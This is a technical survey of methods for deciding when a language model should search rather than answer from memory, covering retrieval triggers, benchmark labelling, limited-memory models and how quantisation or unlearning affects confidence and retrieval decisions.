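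But Wikipedia counts such as page views don't change when a developer damages a model. If the model loses Napoleon's birth date, his page is still just as popular, so a trigger based on page views will still make the model answer from memory. Refitting the threshold helps if the loss falls mainly on obscure facts, but not if a developer has deliberately deleted facts about a famous person.

### Facts chosen because models lacked them

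Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, tried to collect questions that every model would have to look up. They began with 9,336 questions, most of them from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from the least popular part of PopQA. They added news quizzes from October 2023 to January 2024, questions with fast-changing answers, and 100 questions about the diaries of invented people. They asked GPT-4 all of these without giving it documents and kept the 1,271 questions for which its answer shared no word with the correct one. They assumed that weaker models would also fail on these questions, so they counted any answer without a search as a missed retrieval.

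Zhang, Fang and Chen asked models whether to search for the answers to questions that all required a search. GPT-3.5 said yes to 49.3% of the questions, and GPT-4 said yes to 67.6% of a smaller sample. Two smaller models scored higher, Phi-2 at 94.1% and Llama-2 7B at 80.3%. But a model that always says yes would score 100%, so these figures do not show that the smaller models recognised gaps in their knowledge. To detect models that always say yes, the researchers collected 1,514 control questions that GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, could answer from memory.

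Both halves of the benchmark become outdated. News from late 2023 was new to the models of early 2024, but later models may have been trained on it. If a later model answers correctly from memory, the benchmark still records a missed retrieval. For questions whose answers change, the answer key also goes out of date. The questions about invented people should last longest, because a model can learn about them only if the benchmark gets into its training text.

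The control questions fail for the opposite reason. An intact modern model can presumably answer the questions GPT-2 could, but a damaged model may have lost some of the facts it needs through compression or unlearning. The benchmark would count its searches for those facts as needless, even though it was right to search.

Some labels may have been wrong from the start. A filter based on shared words can mark a model as not knowing the answer when it says "USA" and the reference answer is "United States". Zhang, Fang and Chen acknowledge that some of their questions may not need a search. A tester can still use the questions in RetrievalQA, but should discard its labels and test each model again.

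### Asking the model under test

The most direct way to label whether a question needs retrieval is to have the same model, with the same weights, answer it without the search tool. One answer per question is a noisy measure, because a model that picks its words partly at random can be right once and wrong the next time. *KBM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore collected 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the question's score, so 20 correct answers gave a score of 0.67. It set the boundary between known and unknown at 0.9.

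They then repeated the measurement with search results in the prompt. A search was beneficial if the share of correct answers rose, neutral if it stayed the same and harmful if it fell. On one Chinese question set, beneficial searches were most common on questions where the model had scored below 0.8 from memory, while neutral and harmful searches were most common where it had scored higher. This label reflects everything that determines whether retrieval was needed, because it compares the model's answers with and without the search results.

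Where no answer key exists, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how much the 30 answers agreed. Agreement had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it is a usable but imperfect substitute. It misses cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which are the most important ones to catch when testing for confident errors.

| Source of the label | What it costs | What happens when the model loses facts |
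|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject or fact | One count per question | The label stays the same |
| Facts that other models lacked | One filtering run, then nothing | Control questions may become wrong |
| Repeated answers from the model itself | Many answers per question, for every version | The tester measures the label again |

### How a trigger decides to search

Once the tester has labels, they can examine the trigger next. Triggers get their information from different sources, which affects whether they can respond to memory loss.

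Many triggers use the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token. FLARE (2023) has the model draft a piece of text, and if any token's probability falls below a threshold, it runs a search and has the model rewrite the passage. DRAGIN (2024) works similarly but ignores common words such as "the", because uncertainty about them is weak evidence of uncertainty about facts. It also builds its search query from the earlier words that the model weighted most heavily.

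Instead of looking at one token's probability, a trigger can use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

Entropy = − sum over tokens of (probability × log probability)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible.

Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *TARG*, compared entropy with a simpler signal, the margin between the two likeliest tokens. Their procedure has four steps:

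1. The model drafts about 20 tokens of an answer without any documents.
2. At each token, the trigger takes the difference between the scores of the top two candidates and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. With the default setting, this number equals the second candidate's probability divided by the first's.
3. The trigger averages these numbers over the draft.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the system searches and the model answers with the results in its prompt. Otherwise it answers from memory.

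If the top two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the number is 0.5, and if they have 95% and 2%, it is about 0.02. As a third signal, Wang and colleagues tried measuring how often three short sampled drafts disagree at each position.

With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the entropy trigger searched on 52.4% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 80.8% without any search to 74.4%. The margin trigger searched on 0.1% of the questions, and accuracy rose to 83.8%. Searching on 0.1% of questions can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so nearly all of the 3-point rise must come from some other difference between the runs. The disagreement trigger's results are also odd, because it occasionally fired on TriviaQA at a reported threshold of 0.75, even though three drafts cannot give a score above 0.67. The results are stronger evidence that the entropy trigger searched too often than that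 the margin trigger finds the right questions.

They also show how much the need for retrieval depends on the search engine. In all six combinations of model and question set, searching on every question gave lower accuracy than never searching. With Llama on PopQA, accuracy fell from 35.2% to 24.8%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used Google, and their model's average accuracy over 11 question sets rose from 53.4% to 79.2% when it searched every time.

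A developer can also ask the model whether it needs to search. This works with models whose probabilities are hidden, but the answer depends on the prompt. When Zhang, Fang and Chen added the current date and four worked examples to their prompt, GPT-3.5's search rate on the RetrievalQA questions rose from 49.3% to 86.3%. Self-RAG instead trains the model to produce a special token when it should search. On the same questions, it searched on all of them with a threshold of 0.25, on 23% with 0.5 and on none with 0.75.

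The remaining approach is to train a classifier on labelled questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used their known and unknown labels to train a separate 7-billion-parameter model to decide, from each question, whether the answering model should search. They compared each trigger with one that searched equally often but on random questions, a useful check that other studies often omit.

| Trigger | Share of questions searched | Average score | Score with random searches at the same rate |
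|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on accuracy | 67.5% | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| Asking the model | 65.9% | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Self-RAG | 29.7% | 44.6 | 45.6 |

Self-RAG did slightly worse than its own random version, and its score is not comparable with the others because it runs on an older model. Asking the model was less than 2 points better than chance, although its score of 76.3 looks respectable on its own.

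The classifier's training labels describe the answering model at one moment. If a developer later compresses that model and it loses facts, the classifier will keep classifying those facts as known until someone collects new labels and retrains it. A trigger based on the damaged model's probabilities can change when the model does, but it is not guaranteed to change on the questions the model can no longer answer.

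### A comparison of 35 methods

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 methods under the same conditions. Eight were recently published systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN and AdaptiveRAG, which uses a trained classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty, such as the average entropy of the answer's tokens. All used Llama 3.1 8B and a keyword search of Wikipedia, and the researchers scored them with 10 metrics on 500 questions from each of six sets. Three sets have questions that one fact can answer, and three have questions that require combining several.

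The table gives accuracy on three of the six sets, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. 2WikiMultiHopQA is one of the sets whose questions require several facts.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1.00) | 61.0% (1.00) | 37.4% (1.00) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (2.24) | 66.6% (2.06) | 45.6% (2.92) |
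| AdaptiveRAG | 49.6% (0.98) | 62.8% (0.54) | 45.4% (2.64) |
| Average entropy | 49.8% (0.88) | 65.0% (0.30) | 37.8% (0.93) |
| Search exactly when memory fails | 60.8% (0.55) | 73.6% (0.36) | 50.0% (0.68) |

On questions about single facts, average entropy did about as well as the elaborate systems. It ran the language model at most twice per question, while DRAGIN ran it more than four times and one version of a system called Rowen more than 50 times. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the harder sets, the best of the simple measures reached 38.4%, about 7 points below DRAGIN, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues are too generous in describing the simple measures as comparable on the harder sets too. The gap is probably there because the simple measures allowed only one search, and a question that combines two facts may need a second search based on what the first one found.

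Accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a method detected gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers labelled a question as known if the model answered it correctly without documents. They then calculated AUROC, which measures how well a method separates known from unknown questions, with 0.5 being chance. DRAGIN had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, but its AUROC there was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for average entropy. Across all six datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.58 for DRAGIN and from 0.62 to 0.74 for average entropy. DRAGIN's accuracy apparently came from searching several times with good queries, and hardly at all from identifying which questions needed a search.

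The share of correct search decisions can mislead for the same reason as F1. On SQuAD, another of the six sets, the model knew only 17.6% of the answers, so always searching would be right on 82.4% of the questions. DRAGIN got 82% and average entropy 84%, even though their AUROCs were much further apart, at 0.58 and 0.74.

On Natural Questions, the ideal policy in the table, which searches only when the model's memory is wrong, scores 11 points higher than the policy using average entropy. It searches on 55% of questions but is only 16 points more accurate than never searching, so about 70% of its searches still ended in a wrong answer. Its label marks every question the model could not answer from memory, including those where searching did not help.

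The simple measures need a decision rule, which the researchers fitted on training questions from each set. When they fitted the rule on one set and used it on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the rule detected gaps noticeably less well and tended to trigger more searches. On 1,659 questions from real users of a commercial system, average entropy triggered a search for 42% of the questions and scored 0.60 for usefulness, against 0.74 for always searching. An ideal policy would have matched the score for always searching by searching on 48% of the questions, so average entropy was triggering searches on many of the wrong ones.

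Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested a single intact model. Compression causes a different kind of shift because it changes the model while the questions stay the same, and their experiment does not show which signals still work after compression.

### Testing one model at several levels of memory loss

To find out, a tester can take one set of questions and run it on several versions of the same model. The versions might be the original and copies stored with 8, 4 and 3 bits per weight, or copies saved at intervals during further training. The questions, search engine and instructions stay fixed. Each version then goes through three runs:

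- a closed-book run with repeated answers and an instruction to guess, which shows what the version still knows;
- a run with a forced search on every question, which shows what it could find out;
- a run in which it may answer, search or abstain, which shows what it chooses to do.

The first two runs supply new labels for every version, and the tester compares the third with them.

The comparison should track each question across versions of the model. Suppose the original model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions from memory, and a compressed copy still correctly answers 400 of those 600.

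| Group | Questions | Searched before compression | Searched after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before, lost after | 200 | 20% | 60% |
| Known before and after | 400 | 20% | 30% |
| Never known | 400 | 80% | 85% |

Searching rose by 40 points on the lost facts and by 10 on the surviving ones. Ten of the 40 points are therefore a general increase, and the other 30 are a response to the loss. That response is incomplete, because the model misses 40% of the searches it needs for lost facts but only 15% of those it needs for facts it never knew. By testing more levels of damage, the tester can see whether searching increases with slight damage but stops increasing as the damage gets worse.

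The surviving facts are the control set, but they can mislead. Facts that survive compression are probably those the model stored most strongly, so its confidence in them may have been higher even before the damage. A fairer control pairs each lost fact with a surviving one that had a similar closed-book score before the damage, say 28 right answers out of 30, and a similar count of mentions in WiTQA. Further training can also add facts, which the tester should put in a separate group.

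Pairing can mislead if the labels are noisy. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time, both before and after compression. If each version answers once, there is a 25% chance that the first answer is right and the second is wrong, which looks like a lost fact. The trigger has no loss to respond to, but the tester will wrongly conclude that it missed one. To measure this effect, the tester can run the original model twice and count how many facts it appears to lose between runs.

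### Samples and thresholds

More answers per question reduce the noise. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of the measured share of correct answers is 0.16 with 10 answers, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with 100. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked each question 100 times to study confidence. Doing this for several versions of a model takes a lot of compute. Taking 10 answers to every question, and more only for those near the boundary, requires less.

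The right boundary between known and unknown depends on the payoffs. In the earlier scoring example, it would be 0.8. The 0.9 in *KBM* suits a task where errors carry a large penalty, or where searches are reliable and carry a small one. With 30 answers per question and a boundary of 0.9, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of being classed as known, so the tester should check whether the conclusions also hold at 0.7 or 0.8.

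The tester should first set the trigger's threshold on the original model, using questions outside the test, and keep it fixed for every damaged version. This shows how retrieval decisions change when a user compresses a model and changes nothing else. Refitting the threshold for each version then shows whether the trigger's signal still separates what the model knows from what it doesn't. If refitting restores good decisions, the damage only shifted the signal, and a developer can correct for it; otherwise, the signal has lost information.

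One common way to refit the threshold, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is to choose a value that produces a target search rate, such as 20% of questions. This defeats the purpose of refitting after memory loss, because the search rate stays at 20% however many facts the model has lost.

### Wrong answer keys, unreliable graders and leaked questions

An error in the answer key can look like a gap in the model's memory. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, and others had conflicting answers in reputable sources.

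*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. It removed questions whose sources conflicted and near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. It also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. That step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions then in the set, so a change of about 2 points in a model's apparent knowledge can come from the answer key alone.

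The duplicates matter when measuring memory loss because their answers are not independent. If compression destroys the model's information about Colombian municipalities, 119 answers may change together, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

An error in the answer key affects every version of a model equally, so it mostly hides real losses, while random grading errors create apparent losses that aren't real. The grader in these benchmarks is a language model. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on only 2. Haas and colleagues looked for harder cases by grading each answer 10 times and reading those whose grades varied most. Typical cases were a nearly correct number, such as 180 stars per hour where the key gives 200, and a vague reply that could count as either an error or an abstention.

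Even a small grading error rate can matter when few facts disappear. Suppose a model knows 1,000 answers, compression destroys 50 of them, and the grader misjudges 2% of responses at random. About 67 facts will appear lost, 19 of them because of grading errors. The tester should read the apparent losses by hand, along with a sample of the apparent survivors. Damage may also make replies longer or less clear, so the grader's error rate on the original model may not hold for the damaged one.

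Difficult benchmarks are also less useful for testing weak models, which know few of the answers even before compression. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong, and Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all missed. This selection helps when comparing strong models, but GPT-4o-mini got only 8.6% of SimpleQA right, which would be 86 questions out of 1,000. If compression destroyed a fifth of those facts, the tester would have about 17 lost facts to study. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test of facts that interest many users and appear in Wikipedia, but it also removed the easier questions. For small models, WiTQA's common facts are a better starting point.

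Public questions and answers can also get into later training text. A model that learned an answer this way can recall it without searching, so the contamination does not make its closed-book label false. But the model may recall the answer only when the question uses the benchmark's wording, and compression may affect that kind of memory differently from memory of a fact that appeared in many documents. Rewording the questions helps expose such cases. The search engine can leak answers too, by returning a copy of the benchmark, so the tester should block those pages in both the forced and the free run.

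## Experiments on models trained to store few facts

Comparing search behaviour before and after memory loss is easier when the tester controls where facts are stored. Limited memory language models nearly allow this control, because their pretraining puts many facts in a database instead of the weights. The models learn to consult the database as they write. A tester can then block lookups, force them or delete an entry without changing the weights.

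### How the training works

Zhao and colleagues trained their models on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples and marked the rest. Each fact became a database entry with an entity, a relation and a value, 54.6 million entries in all. In the marked text, a lookup comes just before the fact:

Napoleon was born on [look up Napoleon, birth date → 15 August 1769] 15 August 1769.

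Ordinary pretraining penalizes a model for every token it fails to predict, and this pressure is what pushes facts into the weights. Zhao and colleagues removed the pressure for the value inside the lookup:

Loss = − sum over tokens of m × log p(token, given the earlier text)

Here m is 0 for the retrieved value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The second copy of the date still counts toward the loss, but the model can copy it from the lookup, so training does little to make the model memorise it. The tokens that open the lookup and name the entity and relation also count, so the model learns when to look something up the same way it learns to predict the next word.

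In Co-LMLM, Feldman and colleagues dropped the written query. When their model produces the token that opens a lookup, the system takes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed at that point in the text. It then inserts the stored fact whose own list is the closest match. To make these matches useful, the researchers gave every marked fact a question that it answers. Training pulls the hidden state at the fact, f, towards the hidden state at the end of its question, q, and away from the other questions in the same batch:

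Loss for one fact = − log [exp(f·q / 0.07) ÷ sum over questions q′ in the batch of exp(f·q′ / 0.07)]

They average this with the same loss calculated from questions to facts, and add a quarter of the result to the ordinary loss. The models are small, with 135 or 360 million parameters. The researchers trained one of the larger ones on 90 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text, and its store held up to 2.2 billion entries. Keeping facts out of the weights did not noticeably harm that model's general language ability. It averaged 55.1% on five tests of language understanding, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text.

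### What the trigger learns

These models trigger retrieval based on the probability of a single token, which a tester can read at any point in the text, set to zero or override. They have no separate classifier or fitted threshold that could go out of date.

However, the training labels came from annotators that marked whatever read like a fact, without checking what the model could already recall. The trigger therefore learns to detect where a fact is due, whether or not the model lacks it. In a model that stores few facts, the facts marked for lookup are nearly the same as the facts it lacks. But if compression damaged the common knowledge that the annotators had left unmarked, the model might fail to look it up, because it was not trained to do so.

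Zhao and colleagues tried using difficulty to choose which facts to move to the database. They measured how much harder each fact was for an ordinary model to predict than for one with lookups, and moved only the hardest 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. Factual accuracy kept improving as they moved more facts, so they found no advantage in leaving the easy ones in the weights.

The annotators also made mistakes. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 marks in 25 Wikipedia articles, and read several of the articles themselves. The annotators had found 97.4% of the facts, but only 89.1% of their marks were on a real fact that they had not already marked. A model trained on such labels is more likely to learn to make needless lookups than to skip necessary ones. Needless lookups are the less serious mistake here, since forming a query takes about 2 milliseconds, not counting the search.

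### Blocking the lookup

Feldman and colleagues first run a closed-book test, with the lookup tokens blocked. The table compares the 360-million-parameter model trained on web text with an ordinary model trained on the same text. In T-REx, the model completes a factual statement. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a source supports.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with lookup blocked |
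|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Scores fell most on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified, but these drops are weak evidence that the training kept facts out of the weights, because the ordinary model also scored badly on both sets. The PopQA questions used here were the 1,399 about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month, and a model of this size would have stored few of the answers under any training method. The drops do show how much the model depends on its database.

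TriviaQA and T-REx are more informative, because the ordinary model did learn many of those facts. With lookup blocked, Co-LMLM scored about half as high as the ordinary model on TriviaQA and 17 points lower on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on T-REx. Their largest model scored 38.5 without its database, compared with 52.0 for an ordinary model.

On FactScore, however, Co-LMLM did better than the ordinary model even without lookups, possibly because it wrote vaguer claims, which are easier to support. A tester should therefore not treat FactScore as a measure of stored facts.

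Blocking the lookup may also lead to an underestimate of what the weights store. The model has learned to write a fact after seeing it in a lookup, so without one it could fail to produce a fact it has stored. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They tracked how well each model predicted the values inside the lookups during training on invented author biographies. An ordinary model soon predicted them well, while the model with the masked loss continued to predict them badly. This suggests that the model with the masked loss did not store the facts, although the evidence comes from a different model and a small set of invented facts.

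Feldman and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so the model's failures could be invented answers or refusals. Invented answers are more likely, because the model had only been pretrained to continue text and never trained to decline to answer.

### Forcing the lookup

In the second test, Feldman and colleagues examined the timing of the trigger by adding the lookup token to the end of each prompt, so the model had to look something up before it wrote anything. The model still formed the query itself.

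| Model | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | TriviaQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M, Wikipedia | 47.3 → 47.2 | 18.2 → 19.3 | 28.4 → 31.7 | 40.5 → 49.8 |
| 360M, Wikipedia | 46.5 → 46.9 | 21.2 → 21.5 | 31.4 → 33.4 | 47.4 → 53.0 |
| 360M, web text | 50.6 → 53.3 | 21.7 → 27.6 | 36.9 → 43.3 | 54.5 → 59.3 |

The changes range from −0.1 to +9.3 points. They are largest on T-REx, perhaps because each statement ends where the missing fact belongs. T-REx scoring also counts only the first five tokens of the reply, so a late lookup does not improve the score.

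On PopQA, forcing the web-text model to do a lookup corrected 101 of its wrong answers but made 63 of its right answers wrong. This net gain of 38 questions is the 2.7-point gain in the table. If forcing had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000, so the gain is probably real for this model. The other two models' changes on PopQA are too small to interpret.

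These figures also show that better timing of lookups could raise the score to at most about 58%. The model got about 708 of the 1,399 questions right when it chose for itself whether to look things up. A perfect rule for deciding when to force a lookup would add the 101 new right answers without losing the 63. The model got the remaining 42% of questions wrong whether or not it was forced to look them up.

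Forcing a lookup changes the query as well as the timing, because the query is the model's hidden state, which depends on the text so far. When lookups aren't forced, the model may first write "The author of the book is", and those words may help it find an author. Some of the 63 lost answers could therefore come from worse queries. The test also doesn't compare searching with not searching, because the model already looks up many facts without being forced. Calculating missed-retrieval and needless-retrieval rates would also require the blocked run's result for each question.

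The results of Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) are even weaker evidence of whether the model looks things up at the right time, because their evaluation forced or encouraged lookups. According to an earlier version of their paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, they forced a lookup at the missing word in every T-REx statement. For the biographies, they raised the score of the token that opens a lookup by 5, which multiplies its odds by about 150. The results show what the model can do with well-timed lookups, but without this help, it might make fewer of them.

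### Sorting the errors

For the third test, Feldman and colleagues took 100 random PopQA questions and examined the web-text model's mistakes. It got 55 right and 45 wrong:

| Type of error | Number | Forced lookup fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong retrieval: the model looked up the answer but got the wrong text | 32 | Not reported |
| Missing retrieval: the model never looked up the fact in question | 12 | 6 |
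| Misuse: the model retrieved the answer but did not state it | 1 | Not reported |

Wrong retrievals are the largest group, but the label does not identify the cause. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved and stated Bob Woodward. The answer key listed Jonathan Kellerman, but at least five books have that title, so the question is at fault. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer called Philip Tannura, apparently because the search matched the word "photo", and then made a confident error by presenting him as the answer.

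Other wrong retrievals may be due to gaps in the store. Feldman and colleagues could not always confirm that it contained the right answer. They also compressed the hidden states to save memory and did not examine in detail how many errors this caused. A tester could separate these causes by searching the store for the correct answer. If it is missing, no query could have succeeded. Otherwise, the tester can insert it by hand and check whether the model then answers correctly.

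Missing retrieval here also includes cases where the model looks up the wrong fact. When asked for the screenwriter of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. The researchers allowed only 32 tokens for each answer, so the model might have looked up the screenwriter later.

Only one of the 45 errors was a misuse of retrieved text, which suggests that the model is good at repeating what it retrieves. But the retrieved text is usually just a name or a date, and PopQA asks for one fact at a time, so the test hardly involves reasoning. The sample is also small, so these shares are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 82% of errors for wrong retrievals and 16% to 41% for missing retrievals, and misuse could account for as many as 12%.

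### What happens when nothing matches

A similarity search always finds a nearest entry, even if it is irrelevant, so these systems need a rule for rejecting poor matches. Co-LMLM accepts an entry only if its similarity to the query is at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Below that, the system inserts nothing and the model continues writing from its weights. In the forced test, the system also removed the lookup token and temporarily prevented the model from producing another.

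Feldman and colleagues use this rule because the model may know facts the database lacks. That makes sense for common knowledge, but on SimpleQA Verified the model answered only 0.5% of questions correctly from its weights alone. On such questions, a rejected match would nearly always lead to a wrong answer unless the model declined to answer.

Zhao and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.6 and used a different fallback. In the biography test, the system inserted the word "unknown" and the model continued from there. They note that they had not trained the model to handle this and left it for future work. On T-REx, the model continued without a lookup.

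They also argue that a question outside the database will "trigger detectable lookup failures", whereas a conventional model with search falls back on its own memory and may make something up. The software can detect a failed lookup, record it and warn the user. But the model's text doesn't have to include a warning, and under Co-LMLM's rule the model also falls back on its memory.

The cut-off also lets through some bad matches. The entries for Bob Woodward and Philip Tannura must have scored at least 0.7, because the system inserted them. A higher cut-off might have rejected them, but it would also reject some correct entries. To find a good setting, a tester could record the similarity of every match and use AUROC to check how well it separates right entries from wrong ones, but neither team reports doing this.

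### KARLA and an explicit failure signal

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) added lookups to existing models instead of training new ones. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to query YAGO, a public database of 109 million facts. GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs from the database's entries. Each relation, such as place of birth, has its own token, which the model produces to look up that kind of fact. As in the earlier work, the retrieved values don't count towards the loss.

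During KARLA's training, the researchers also replaced the retrieved value with a failure token in 10% of cases, so that the model would learn to continue from its own memory. They then tested what happens when every lookup fails.

| Model and database | PopQA | Share of biography claims supported | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, full database | 78.6% | 53.0% | 40.5 |
| 0.6B, every lookup fails | 17.7% | 23.2% | 40.0 |
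| 8B, full database | 80.6% | 57.3% | 39.4 |
| 8B, every lookup fails | 27.2% | 35.9% | 38.9 |

The last column matters most for confident errors. The smaller model made almost as many claims when every lookup failed as when lookups could succeed, although far fewer of the claims were true. Its unsupported claims rose from roughly 19 per biography to 31, and the larger model's rose from 17 to 25. The failure signal didn't make either model write less. Crespin and colleagues did not measure whether the wording became more cautious, but they had trained the models to continue after a failed lookup rather than admit that a fact was missing.

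KARLA's models keep what Qwen3 had learned, so they are not memory-degrading models. Without the database, they scored about the same on PopQA as the original Qwen3 models, which got 16.4% and 27.3%. Their PopQA scores with the database are also hard to compare with Co-LMLM's, because Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names in the questions with exact Wikipedia titles, which removes problems like the one with *Rage*. They also added a short description of each subject to the prompt. Without the descriptions, the smallest model's score fell from 78.6% to 56.0%.

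A further experiment tested whether the model uses the database's answer when it conflicts with the model's memory. The researchers gave 400 entities the facts of other entities of the same type, so that Paris might have London's population. A KARLA model with 4 billion parameters gave the new answer to 96.1% of the questions. A model without this training, given the new facts in its prompt, did so for 87.3% of the questions, and for only 77.8% of those about the most popular quarter of entities. Its memory was probably strongest for those entities, and it sometimes returned to the old answer. Training a model to rely on lookups may therefore also help when its memory produces confident but wrong answers.

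### The missing test: deleting the entry a question needs

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Feldman and colleagues measure stated confidence, calibration or abstention. Both teams do delete database entries, for an unlearning benchmark about fictional authors. It tests whether the model then behaves like one that never learned about the deleted authors, and whether it still performs well on everything else. Both systems passed, but a model that never learned about an author may well make up a birthplace when asked for one, so a system can pass this test and still make confident errors.

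A direct test would be to delete the entry for a question that the model currently answers correctly and ask the question again. Deleting the entry leaves the weights unchanged, so the model should decline unless it can answer from them. Suppose the tester deletes Napoleon's birth date. The nearest remaining entry might be his brother Joseph's. If its similarity is above 0.7, the system will insert the wrong date and the model will probably copy it. If it is below 0.7, the model may write a plausible date from its weights.

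The tester should therefore record whether the model still attempts a lookup, how similar the best remaining entry is, and whether the model copies that entry, answers from memory or declines. Questions whose entries remain in place would serve as the control set. In Co-LMLM, the tester must also find every copy of a fact, because each marked mention in the training documents has its own entry. Using facts about invented authors avoids most of that work, since those facts appear only in text that the tester supplied.

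The same set-up could test whether training a model to say "I don't know" after some failed lookups reduces confident errors. KARLA trains a model to continue from memory after a failed lookup. A developer could change some of those training examples to end in "I don't know", choosing facts that the model cannot produce when its lookups are blocked. Repeating the deletion test on new facts would show whether the model had learned to decline when a lookup fails, and whether it still answered the questions it could get right from memory.

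## Experiments on models that lose facts after training

Compression and unlearning change a trained model's weights, so a tester can compare the model's confidence before and after it loses facts. Few experiments separate the facts the model lost from those it kept. Most compare averages over a whole question set, which can show whether confidence and accuracy moved together but not whether confidence fell on questions about the facts the model lost.

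### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Quantisation often rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies on nine question sets, giving 72 comparisons per quantisation method. Across six methods, the copy was less accurate in 76% to 85% of comparisons, but its expected calibration error was worse in only 58% to 67%. The 58% represents 42 of 72 comparisons, not far from the 36 expected by chance. The Brier score got worse about as often as accuracy did, probably because it also depends on accuracy.

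A model's confidence can change even when its answer does not. Yang and colleagues give an invented example in which the original model assigns two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, while its copy assigns them 95% and 5%. Accuracy is the same, but if each model searched whenever its confidence was below 80%, the original would look the answer up and the copy would not.

They also work out which answers quantisation can change. Suppose the model's score for its preferred answer, before conversion to probabilities, exceeds the runner-up's by γ. The runner-up overtakes only if it gains more than γ relative to the preferred answer, so the answer cannot change if every score changes by less than γ/2.

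The same arithmetic limits how confident the model can be in a new wrong answer. If no score changes by more than ε, the new answer can lead the old one by at most 2ε − γ. With γ = 1, a model choosing between two options is 73% confident. If ε = 0.6, the answer can flip, but the new one leads by at most 0.2, which corresponds to 55% confidence. Slight rounding therefore flips only answers the model was unsure of, and leaves it unsure of the new ones. The scores must change a lot before the model makes a confident error about a fact it once held firmly.

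Yang and colleagues propose a way to preserve a model's confidence when it is quantised. Many quantisers run a small sample of text through the model to decide how to round its weights. Yang and colleagues fill part of that sample with questions on which the original model was nearly undecided. Making these questions 75% of the sample worked best for deciding whether a passage answers a question, while smaller shares worked better for ordinary multiple choice.

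The original model's confidence is the wrong target, though, for a model that is losing facts. If quantisation removed Napoleon's birth date but preserved the model's confidence about it, the model would produce a confident error.

### Confidence in different subjects

An average over all questions can also hide opposite changes in different subjects. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct 3,000 TriviaQA questions, once with 16-bit weights and once with between 5 and 6 bits per weight. He measured the model's confidence as the average log probability of the tokens in its answer.

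His main measure comes from the psychology of perception, where researchers compare how well people do a task with how well they judge their own performance. The first quantity is d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of performance on the task. The second is meta-d′, the value of d′ at which an ideal judge would show the observed match between confidence and correctness. Then:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

The ratio is 1 when confidence is as informative as the model's performance would predict, lower when it is less informative, and higher when it is more informative. Cacioli also calculated AUROC, which does not require this division.

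| Subject | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, quantised | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Science | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| Geography | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| History | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.672 | 0.669 |

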